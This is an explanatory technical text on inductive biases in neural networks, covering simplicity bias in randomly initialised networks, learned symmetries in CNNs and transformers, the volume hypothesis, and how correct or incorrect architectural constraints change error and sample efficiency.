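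In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) asked systems that process images and text whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, was right 99.5% of the time for photographs and 75.6% for handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where guessing gives 50%. The two tests used different angles, and the answers also depend on the language model, so the drop doesn't directly measure the image encoder. Still, a system that had learned rotation as a general rule should not need to recognise an object to tell whether it has been rotated.

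### Unfamiliar images and one-pixel shifts

Learned symmetry can also weaken on unfamiliar images. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that compares new inputs with stored training examples. If it trains on shifted copies, it becomes invariant to shifts of the patterns it has stored, but not of different patterns.

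Gruver and colleagues found this kind of gap in modern networks. Equivariance error was higher on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and higher still on microscope pictures of tissue and photographs of retinas. CNNs and ViTs had similar gaps. Convolution evidently did little to narrow the gap, because aliasing means that a CNN must also learn much of its symmetry.

Invariance learned on one kind of image partly carries over to others. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) trained networks to be invariant to chosen transformations and tested them on other kinds of images. On every dataset, these networks remained more invariant than networks without this training, although the invariance carried over less well to random patterns than to pictures of objects.

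Even on familiar images, a network's features can change when its predicted label does not. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the frame of a photograph by one pixel, so that it lost a row or column of pixels at one edge and gained one at the opposite edge. They checked whether any such shift changed the predicted label, and whether it changed which of 1,300 pictures of the same class had the most similar features.

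| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Label never changed | Most similar picture never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 86.45% | 46.33% |
| ConvNeXt-L (a large CNN) | 83.47% | 94.35% | 65.58% |
| DINOv2 (a ViT) | 84.11% | 93.45% | 62.42% |
| Alias-free CNN | 74.91% | 97.28% | 89.77% |

The last column is a demanding test, because several pictures of the same class may be almost equally similar, so a tiny change can reorder them. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the values themselves. DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of images, was about as stable as ConvNeXt-L. The alias-free CNN of Michaeli and colleagues was far more stable than either, although less accurate. The picture it ranked as most similar still changed in about one case in ten, because its guarantee applies only to images that wrap around at the edges, and a real camera movement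 brings new content into the frame.

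## What general-purpose networks prefer by default

A ViT can learn locality and approximate shift equivariance from images, although its architecture also allows countless functions that fit the training images and have neither property. Its designers built in very little knowledge of images, and a fully connected network has none built in, so something else must make the useful functions more likely. The functions that these networks compute before any training partly explain this preference.

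### Functions from random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small fully connected network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3 \times 10^{38}$), and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

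If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would practically never give the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The $r$-th most common function had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

so the most common one should appear about once in 89 draws. If this formula holds all the way down the list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

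To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which roughly counts the new patterns that a compression program meets as it reads along. A string of zeros scores low and a string of coin flips scores high. All the common functions had low scores, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

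Here $\tilde K(f)$ is the measured complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$.

The bound holds because a common output always has a short description. At most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Specifying one of them requires only a description of the network, which is short, and the function's position in the list of most probable functions, which takes 10 bits. The bound means that only simple functions can be very probable, but it doesn't prove that a network is biased.

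Other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function, gave similar results. A four-layer CNN with random weights also tended to give simple labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### Weakening the bias

None of this shows that the bias is why trained networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out that earlier studies could hardly change the bias, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. They changed it using tanh, an S-shaped activation function. In a ten-layer tanh network with seven binary inputs, larger random weights make complex functions more common.

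Mingard and colleagues trained some networks from small starting weights and others from large ones, all to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with large starting weights, and so a weaker simplicity bias, generalised much worse. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance.

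Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average function, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions. About $2^K$ functions have complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their total probability is proportional to $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. With $\alpha = 0.9$, functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times likelier, although each is $2^{90}$ times less likely. The networks with small weights were close to $\alpha = 1$.

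Another experiment varied the size of the model class by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. With 100 training inputs, the error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made the random learner steadily worse but made little difference to the networks with the strong simplicity bias. This is direct evidence that extra functions do harm only if the learner is likely to choose them.

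Larger starting weights change both the distribution over functions and where gradient descent begins, so comparing small and large weights does not isolate the effect of the distribution. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict what trained networks would learn without simulating training. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in what trained networks learned, for several targets and training set sizes. Fully connected tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also generalised worse with larger starting weights.

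### What makes random networks simple

Simplicity bias is not a property of all neural networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, fed pairs of numbers from a regular grid into untrained networks and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured its complexity in three ways. One was Lempel-Ziv compression. Another broke the picture down into waves and took their average frequency,

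$$C = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A picture made up of nine parts frequency 1 and one part frequency 10 would score 1.9. The remaining measure did the same with polynomials, using their order in place of frequency. All three gave closely related results.

| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
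|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width | Other activations, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the constants added in each layer | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal values together, as attention does |

With ReLU, nearly every random network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function without adding wiggles. Tanh turns into a sudden step as its input grows, and stacking steps makes the function more jagged. Layer normalisation rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread, which cancels the effect of weight size. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the nonlinearities.

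Teney and colleagues also designed a network without any preference among frequencies. Its output is a sum of waves, and its weights set the waves' strengths and positions, so random weights produce something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is practically useless for prediction. Gradient descent evidently doesn't supply enough bias by itself for a network to generalise when its architecture has none.

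Simplicity bias can also be harmful. In one experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and a band of colour, and both indicated the label during training. Networks with the strongest simplicity bias relied on the colour. Those with a moderate bias were best at recognising the digits when the colour no longer helped.

### Language models and the effect of size

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for the same bias in language models. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position $i$ by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the formula $(2+i)\times i$ gives a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest encoded formula that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned exponentially lower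 probabilities to more complex sequences.

GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 models, drawing new random weights for each sequence. These produced repetitive sequences, such as 0, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0, 1, far more often than chance would. Trained GPT-2 models preferred them even more strongly. Some of the effect in untrained models may be copying, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read words and to choose the next one, which favours repeating the last word. But the activation function also matters. Teney and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2 produced simpler sequences with ReLU than with tanh or sine, as fully connected networks do.

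A preference for simple functions can help even a specialised architecture on data it wasn't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on web pages, into images with one pixel per column, and trained a small CNN on them. The CNN generalised well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated and so locality and weight sharing didn't help. Goldblum and colleagues attribute almost all of this generalisation to the CNN's preference for simple functions.

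Larger models may have a stronger simplicity bias. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. But it had also learned more from its training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Qiu and colleagues' finding that larger language models take fewer bits to describe has the same limitation. Wilson lists adding parameters as one way to create a soft bias.

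Experiments with random weights, which rule out the effects of training, don't show that size strengthens the bias towards simple functions. In Teney and colleagues' tests, width made no difference, and depth either made no difference or increased complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise expected that, once a network can express every function, adding parameters would hardly change how likely each function is. If size strengthens the bias at all, it therefore seems to do so through training. Even if size had no effect on the bias, that would contradict the usual intuition, because widening a network would add functions to its model class without weakening its preference for simple ones.

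### The optimiser or the volume of good solutions

If simple functions take up most of the weight space, an optimiser may only need to find some setting of the weights that fits the data in order to generalise, an idea called the volume hypothesis. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) tested it with "guess-and-check", which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as those trained by stochastic gradient descent, and so were networks trained by a trial-and-error search that computes no gradients.

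Guess-and-check is feasible only for tiny training sets. If a random network had an even chance of getting each binary label right, it would take about 1,000 draws to fit 10 labels and about $10^{30}$ to fit 100. A favourable bias lowers these numbers, but not enough to test the hypothesis on a full dataset.

Teney and colleagues reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not with their network that has no frequency preference. They conclude that the result depends mainly on which functions the weights tend to produce, and that the original paper's title is slightly misleading in emphasising the loss landscape.

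Peleg and Hein (2024) found that widening helped networks trained by gradient descent but not those drawn at random, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimiser. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a similar result for matrix factorisation, in which a learner fills in the missing entries of a table by writing it as a product of matrices. Guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, but better as more of them are multiplied together.

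The entries of a product of wide random matrices behave roughly like independent random numbers, so finding a product that matches a table's known entries gives little information about the missing ones. When many random matrices are multiplied, a single simple pattern tends to dominate the product, which helps if the true table is also simple.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) defend the volume hypothesis for ordinary ReLU networks, provided that a much smaller network could explain the data. Their argument builds on work by Buzaglo and colleagues, in which each weight has one of $q$ possible values. Suppose a network of width $w$ computes the right function. A network of width $W$ and depth $D$ can contain it by using $w$ units in each layer and ignoring the rest. In each layer, the $w \times W$ weights leading into these units must have the right values, including zeros for connections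 from the ignored units. Nearly all the other weights can have any value.

A random draw therefore contains the small network with a probability of about $q^{-wWD}$, which is tiny but far larger than $q^{-W^2D}$, the probability of any one setting of all the weights. With $w = 10$ and $W = 1{,}000$, only 1% of the weights need specific values. By the same reasoning as the Occam bound, the number of training examples needed grows with the number of these weights, not with the size of the whole network.

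Continuous weights complicate the proof, because the probability of drawing any exact value is zero. Madhow and Wang show that the small network still works if each weight is only approximately right, and that enough of the weight space meets this condition. Up to constants and logarithms, the share of wrong predictions on new data is at most

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

where $d$ is the depth of the small network and $n$ the number of training examples. The VC dimension of the large network would give something closer to $W^2D^2/n$. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside a large one of width 1,000 and depth 30, the new bound is about 1,000 times lower.

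The bound still grows with $W$, which agrees with the finding that width hurts guess-and-check. It also weakens quickly if the network must fit some wrong training labels. When a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes roughly $W\epsilon$. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of labels wrong, that is about 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks with so many parameters generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and they claim to answer only the first question. The evidence suggests that the volume of good solutions explains much of why these networks generalise at all, but the optimiser's contribution isn't always small. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, gradient descent on MNIST clearly beat a typical network that fit the training data, especially when there were few training images.

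### Finding a few relevant inputs among many

Besides simplicity, transformers have preferences of their own, including one for functions that depend on only a few of the inputs, wherever these are. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2022) proved that a single attention head with weights of limited size can represent such functions, and that the number of examples needed to learn them grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

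The softmax makes this possible. If one item out of $T$ is relevant and its attention score exceeds all the others by $\ln T + 3$, it gets about 95% of the attention weight. The required gap is 9.9 for a thousand items and 16.8 for a million, so an input a thousand times longer needs weights less than twice as large. The amount of information to be learned also grows slowly. Choosing three relevant positions takes 27 bits among a thousand and 57 among a million.

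Other architectures can represent the same functions and still need more data. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, studied a task in which the correct output at each position depends on $q$ items elsewhere in a sequence of length $N$, and the input includes their positions. A one-layer transformer with at least $q$ attention heads can learn this task, and the number of examples it needs hardly depends on $N$. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item and keep a running summary, need a number of examples that grows as a power of $N$. In a simpler version of the task, recurrent networks can also learn from few examples, but feedforward networks, which have no attention or running summary, need at least on the order of $N$ examples.

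These lower bounds hold even with unlimited computing power, so they concern the data, not the difficulty of optimisation. The task is made to suit attention, but language also often requires retrieving a few items identified by the context. For example, a pronoun may refer to a name many sentences earlier.

### Rotations come more easily than stretches

A plain transformer also learns some symmetries much more readily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify point clouds, which are three-dimensional shapes given as lists of coordinates. It had two layers, one attention head in each, and no position encoding. They varied how many transformed copies of each shape the training set contained, then measured accuracy on transformed test shapes and how much transforming a shape changed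 the predicted probabilities.

They used ModelNet10, a standard collection of everyday objects in ten categories, and a synthetic dataset of five kinds of shape. The table gives the approximate order on ModelNet10 and how many numbers it takes to specify each transformation.

| Transformation | Numbers needed | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 1 | very easy |
| Shift | 3 | very easy |
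| Rotation | 3 | easy, with more copies |
| Rotation and shift | 6 | harder |
| Rotation, shift and scaling | 7 | harder |
| Linear maps that preserve volume and orientation | 8 | hardest group |
| All invertible linear maps | 9 | hardest group |
| All invertible linear maps with shifts | 12 | hardest group |

Santos-Escriche and colleagues attribute the gap between the last three rows and the rest to angles, which rotation, shifting and scaling preserve but general linear maps do not. But the order of the rows also follows the middle column almost exactly. Larger families of transformations need more copies to cover them, so some of the difficulty may have nothing to do with transformers. The synthetic shapes are better evidence for the role of angles, because the transformer learned even the seven-number combination efficiently but struggled with the eight-number family.

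Attention scores suggest why rotation is easy. Let $X$ be the table of coordinates, with one row per point, and $R$ a rotation, so that the rotated shape is $XR$. The table of all dot products between points, called the Gram matrix, does not change:

$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

For example, the points $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have dot product 1. A quarter turn takes them to $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, whose dot product is also 1. Doubling the first coordinate of the original points gives $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$, with dot product 4. The Gram matrix contains everything about a shape that rotations and reflections leave unchanged.

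Attention computes something very similar. Ignoring a scaling factor, its scores are

$$QK^\top = X B X^\top, \qquad B = W_Q W_K^\top$$

If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the scores are a multiple of the Gram matrix, so rotation leaves them unchanged. If $B$ instead picks out only the first coordinate, the score for the two points above falls from 1 to 0 after the quarter turn. To ignore rotation, training therefore needs to find a suitable $B$, and it doesn't have to be exactly a multiple of the identity. Adding the same amount to every score in a row has no effect after the softmax, so only the differences within each row have to stay the same:

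$$x_i^\top (RBR^\top - B)(x_j - x_k) = 0 \quad \text{for all points } i, j, k$$

The trained networks behaved as this mechanism predicts. After training with 16 rotated copies per shape, the attention weights for new shapes hardly changed under rotation. This isn't conclusive, since attention weights that barely depended on the input would also be stable, and the value vectors that attention averages can still rotate. (A real transformer also converts the coordinates to longer vectors first, so the algebra above is a simplified version.)

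The mechanism for shifts is different. Attention settled on a single landmark point, and its output pointed in the opposite direction to the original vectors, as it would if the network subtracted the landmark from every point. Subtracting the first point from points at 2, 5 and 9 on a line gives 0, 3 and 7, and the result is the same if all three points are first shifted by 10. The subtraction depends on residual connections. Without them, a small attention-only network couldn't both become invariant to shifts and classify the shapes well. Invariance to scaling comes mostly from layer normalisation, which divides out the size of the vectors.

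Networks trained only on small transformations also handled larger ones, unlike the networks that failed to recognise digits at angles missing from their training images. The form of the input probably matters. Rotating a point cloud multiplies every coordinate vector by the same matrix, which leaves the dot products between them unchanged, whereas rotating an image moves its content to different pixels. Santos-Escriche and colleagues didn't test images, and their networks were small.

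### Parity and other functions that are hard to learn

Parity, whether the number of ones in the input is odd, can be computed by a very short program but is hard for transformers to learn. A transformer can represent it for inputs of a fixed length if its weights are set by hand so that attention averages all the bits and the next layer maps the average to "odd" or "even". With 100 bits, that layer must give opposite answers for averages only 0.01 apart, such as 0.50 and 0.51. With 1,000 bits, the difference is only 0.001, so after a tiny change in the weights the network no longer computes parity correctly.

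The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. It is 1 for a function that returns the first bit and $n$ for parity on $n$ bits. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of a long input sit at isolated points in weight space, where almost any small change makes them worse. Such functions take up little volume in weight space and are hard for gradient descent to reach, so training tends to find less sensitive functions that fit the same examples.

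The difficulty largely disappears if the transformer writes down a running parity after each bit, because each step then depends on only two bits. Parity also shows that "simple" can mean different things, since it has a short program but high sensitivity to its input bits. Transformers evidently favour low sensitivity.

Fully connected networks have a similar problem with high frequencies. Teney and colleagues trained them to add up several whole numbers between 0 and 15 and decide whether the remainder after dividing the sum by $M$ fell in the lower part of its range. The smaller $M$ is, the more often the correct answer switches as the sum grows. A ReLU network generalised with $M = 10$, but with $M = 7$ and $M = 4$ it could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new examples. Some networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations solved all three versions once the researchers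 tuned the scale of the activation's input. The faster-switching targets needed a larger scale, which shifts the bias towards complex functions.

One can also learn a transformer's nonlinearities from data. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (ICLR 2026) replaces the standard activation function and the softmax with functions learned for a particular dataset. It then trains the modified architectures on other datasets to see whether a bias that helps with one task also helps with another.

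On small algorithmic tasks, the modified transformers learned much faster, generalised much better and varied less from run to run, but their architectures were very task-specific. The activation curves tuned on mathematics in the earlier experiments were similarly specialised. On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but carried over much better between datasets and between the two domains. The standard transformer is therefore rarely the best design for any one task, but the simple changes that improve it most on one task tend to make it less useful for others.

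## What a correct constraint saves and a wrong one costs

A constraint that helps a model on one task often makes it less useful for others. We can work out when a constraint helps by splitting test error into parts that the constraint affects differently.

Let $h^*$ be the best possible predictor, $h_M$ the best function in the model class, $h_S$ the function in the class with the lowest training error, and $\hat h$ the function that training actually returns. Then

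$$L_{\mathcal D}(\hat h)-L_{\mathcal D}(h^*)=\underbrace{L_{\mathcal D}(h_M)-L_{\mathcal D}(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L_{\mathcal D}(h_S)-L_{\mathcal D}(h_M)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L_{\mathcal D}(\hat h)-L_{\mathcal D}(h_S)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

*Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) follows Bottou and Bousquet in splitting error into approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Approximation error arises because even the best function in the class is imperfect, so more data cannot reduce it. Estimation error arises because the sample is finite, and optimisation error arises because training does not find the function in the class that best fits that sample. Enlarging the class lowers approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but people commonly expect it to raise estimation error, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes.

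That expectation is only a rule of thumb, because the estimation error also depends on which well-fitting function the learner prefers.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures optimisation error on the training set, where it can't be negative. The equation above then becomes an inequality whose middle term is twice the largest gap between training error and true risk anywhere in the class. Like the Rademacher bound, this inequality guarantees nothing for networks that can memorise random labels, although the original equation still holds for them.

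### Where a restricted and a flexible learner cross

Suppose the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of 100 independent inputs, each with variance 1, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. A flexible learner estimates all 100 weights. A restricted learner estimates ten and fixes the other 90 at zero. This hard constraint is slightly wrong, because the squares of the true values of those 90 weights add up to $a = 0.05$.

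Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact expected error of least squares when the inputs and the noise follow bell curves. With $p$ inputs and at least $p+2$ examples, it is

$$(\sigma^2+a)\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

The table leaves out the unavoidable noise of 1. Optimisation error is zero for both learners, because least squares has an exact solution.

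| Examples | Restricted: approximation | Restricted: estimation | Restricted: total | Flexible: total, all estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.106 | 1.010 |
| 500 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.251 |
| 1,901 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

Setting the two errors equal gives the crossing point. With $D$ inputs in total and more than $D+1$ examples, it is

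$$n = D+1+\frac{(D-p)\,\sigma^2}{a}$$

which is 1,901 here. If the omitted weights mattered ten times as much, the learners would cross at 281 examples, and if they mattered a tenth as much, at 18,101. More noise also moves the crossing to larger samples. If the constraint is exactly right, $a$ is zero and the flexible learner never catches up.

The first ViT experiments show a similar pattern. A ViT did worse than a ResNet when trained on 9 million images and better when trained on 90 million. But neural networks differ from linear regressions, and newer CNNs performed about as well as ViTs at 4 billion images, so convolution itself may not have been the constraint that limited the ResNet.

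The formula changes when there are fewer examples than inputs. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squares. In their example there are 40 examples and 100 inputs, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise has variance 0.04. As inputs are added in random order, the expected error rises without limit near 40 inputs and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. The error is lowest with all 100 inputs, at 0.67 including noise.

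If we instead add the most useful inputs first, with squared weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the formula gives an error of 0.12 with the best 14 inputs. Choosing 14 at random would give an average error of 1.40. The largest class therefore has a lower error than a class constrained at random, but a higher error than one constrained using knowledge of the task.

### The saving from a correct symmetry

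Designers often do know a task's symmetry. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate how much building it into a model improves generalisation. They split any predictor $f$ into a symmetric part and a remainder $f^\perp$ that averages to zero over all the transformations. For invariance, averaging the predictions over all transformed copies of an input removes the remainder.

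If the true function has the symmetry, this averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly $\mathbb{E}\big[\|f^\perp(x)\|^2\big]$, the average squared size of the remainder. This holds because symmetric functions and remainders are uncorrelated, provided that inputs are as likely after a transformation as before it. That condition would fail for rotations if, say, the inputs were photographs and nearly all were upright.

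For least squares with $d$ inputs and more than $d+1$ examples, the expected saving is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1}$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions in the weights that the symmetry rules out. Take 100 inputs, 200 examples and a noise variance of 1 again. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all the weights must be equal, so the symmetry rules out 99 of the 100 directions. It saves 1.00 of the flexible learner's 1.01. If only the sign of one input doesn't matter, the symmetry rules out a single direction and saves 0.01. Both constraints are correct, but one is worth a hundred times as much as the other.

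Elesedy and Zaidi show that constraining a linear model to respect a correct symmetry gives it lower error than ordinary training does. Earlier theory had mostly proved tighter upper bounds on a symmetric model's error, which left open the possibility that ordinary training finds nearly symmetric functions anyway and the constraint makes no difference. With fewer training examples than input dimensions, the constraint reduces error even without noise, because the data leave part of the function undetermined and the smallest weights that fit the data are not usually symmetric.

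### A task that CNNs learn from a constant number of examples

Neural networks are harder to analyse because a wide enough fully connected network can represent any CNN, so a difference in how much data they need must come from training as well as architecture. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved such a difference in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* without having to track the course of training.

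Their inputs consist of $2d$ independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares:

$$h^*(x)=+1 \;\text{ if }\; x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2 \,>\, x_{d+1}^2+\dots+x_{2d}^2, \;\text{ and }\; -1 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

A two-layer CNN that squares each value and adds up each half has four parameters, and its VC dimension is 3 whatever $d$ is. The number of examples it needs depends on the desired error but not on $d$. For a fully connected network under standard training, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $d^2$.

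The proof uses a symmetry of the training procedure. The first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the input by a table of weights. If we rotate every input (as a list of numbers, not as a picture) and rotate the first layer's weights to match, the network's outputs stay the same. Starting weights drawn from a bell curve are equally likely in every rotated version, and each step of gradient descent rotates with the data. A network trained and tested on rotated data therefore makes the same predictions, on average over the starting weights, as one trained and tested on the original data.

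A simpler task shows why this is a handicap. Each input has $d$ entries, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that entry. A procedure that ignores rotations can use only the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. If an input's nonzero entry is in a position where no training example had one, the input is at right angles to every training example, and the network does no better than chance on it. With fewer than $d/2$ examples, at least half of the test inputs have their nonzero entry in such a position, so the error is at least 1/4.

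In the main task, the inputs are equally likely in every direction, so rotating them changes only the labelling rule. A fully connected network that learns the original rule therefore also learns every rotated version from the same number of examples. These versions include a family with $d(d-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, or about 1.2 million for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. Picking out one member of the family takes a number of bits proportional to $d^2$, and each label provides at most one bit.

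The result covers stochastic gradient descent with starting weights drawn from a bell curve, including versions with momentum, a penalty on squared weights, or any schedule of learning rates. It does not cover the common optimisers Adam and AdaGrad, which scale the step for each weight separately, because rotating the inputs changes how they train the network. The order of the inputs still makes no difference to them, so a fully connected network trained with either one would do equally well on images whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way.

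Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for these optimisers. Each image is a row of $d$ pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the task is to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. To reach an error of 1/4, a fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples, or 100 for a row of 1,000 pixels. A two-layer CNN has a 99% chance of learning the task perfectly from nine examples.

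These tasks suit CNNs unusually well, and in the first one the architecture already encodes most of the solution. Li and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by whether the red or the green channel was stronger overall, and small CNNs consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of hidden units. The theorem doesn't carry over to ViTs, because a ViT uses the same weights for every patch and so is affected by rotations of the whole input.

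### Transformers and CNNs on artificial languages

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares CNNs with transformers on artificial languages. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces this symbol with $s$ symbols from the level below, and further rules replace each of those, down to the lowest level, whose symbols are the words. Each level has $v$ symbols, each symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, and the rules are the same at every position. The network has to predict the last word of a sentence from the others.

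To do this efficiently, a learner must discover the hidden symbols. Two groups of words that stand for the same hidden symbol are interchangeable, so they have the same correlation with the last word. The learner can sort the groups by symbol once it has enough sentences to distinguish these correlations from chance. The correlations weaken as the path through the tree gets longer, so each additional link multiplies the number of sentences needed by $m$.

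A learner that treats each position separately must detect the correlation between the last word and distant groups of words. Finding the hidden symbols $\ell$ levels up then takes about $v\,m^{2\ell+1}/(1-f)$ examples, where $f = m/v^{s-1}$ is the share of possible groups that the language uses. A learner that uses the same rules everywhere can learn them near the last word, where correlations are strong, and apply them to the whole sentence. It can then correlate the last word with hidden symbols, which are fewer links away, so it needs only about $v\,m^{\ell+2}/(1-f)$ examples.

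The table gives the results of these formulas for $v=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, one of the languages that Cagnetta and colleagues tested.

| Levels uncovered | Each position separately | Same rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

With $n$ examples, the excess loss (the loss above the best possible value) should shrink in proportion to $n^{\log f/(2\log m)}$ for the first learner and $n^{\log f/\log m}$ for the second. In this language, the exponents are $-1/2$ and $-1$, so cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes 100 times as much data for the first learner and ten times as much for the second. In the experiments, transformers followed the first prediction and CNNs the second, for several values of $m$ and $v$. The CNN's relative lead therefore grows with more data, unlike the restricted learner's lead in the regression example,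 where the constraint was slightly wrong.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested a network with local connections but separate weights at each position. It kept up with the CNN for the first two drops in loss, then slowed to the transformer's rate, so weight sharing rather than locality seems to explain the CNN's faster improvement later on. After a delay, a transformer trained with the CNN's optimiser improved at the same rate as one trained with Adam, so the choice of optimiser does not explain the CNN's advantage.

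This leaves something unexplained, because a transformer also uses the same matrices at every position. One possible reason it behaves differently from the CNN is that its position vectors make the same group of words look different in different places. The transformer also has to learn which words form a group, whereas each of the CNN's filters covers exactly one group.

The CNN matched the task unusually well, with one layer for each level of the tree. The transformer was simplified and had no feed-forward layers. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that attention might have an advantage on languages with irregular trees or context-dependent rules. In the retrieval task of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, which has no such tree, a transformer needed far fewer examples than the models it was compared with.

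### Symmetries that do not hold

Building a symmetry into a model adds approximation error if the task lacks that symmetry. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases, which can occur together in one task. In a digit classifier that is invariant to half turns, the symmetry is correct for a 0, because a 0 turned upside down is still a 0. It is incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, meaning that the rotated digit never occurs in the data.

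An incorrect symmetry constraint sets a lower bound on a model's error. An invariant classifier must give the same label to all inputs that the transformations turn into one another. At best, it chooses the most common correct label in each set and gets the rest wrong. Suppose 12% of all digits are 6s and 8% are 9s, and every 9 is an upside-down copy of a 6 in the data. The best invariant classifier labels them all "6" and is wrong on 8% of all digits, however many examples it is trained on. For regression, Wang and colleagues derive a similar lower bound from how much the correct output varies within each set.

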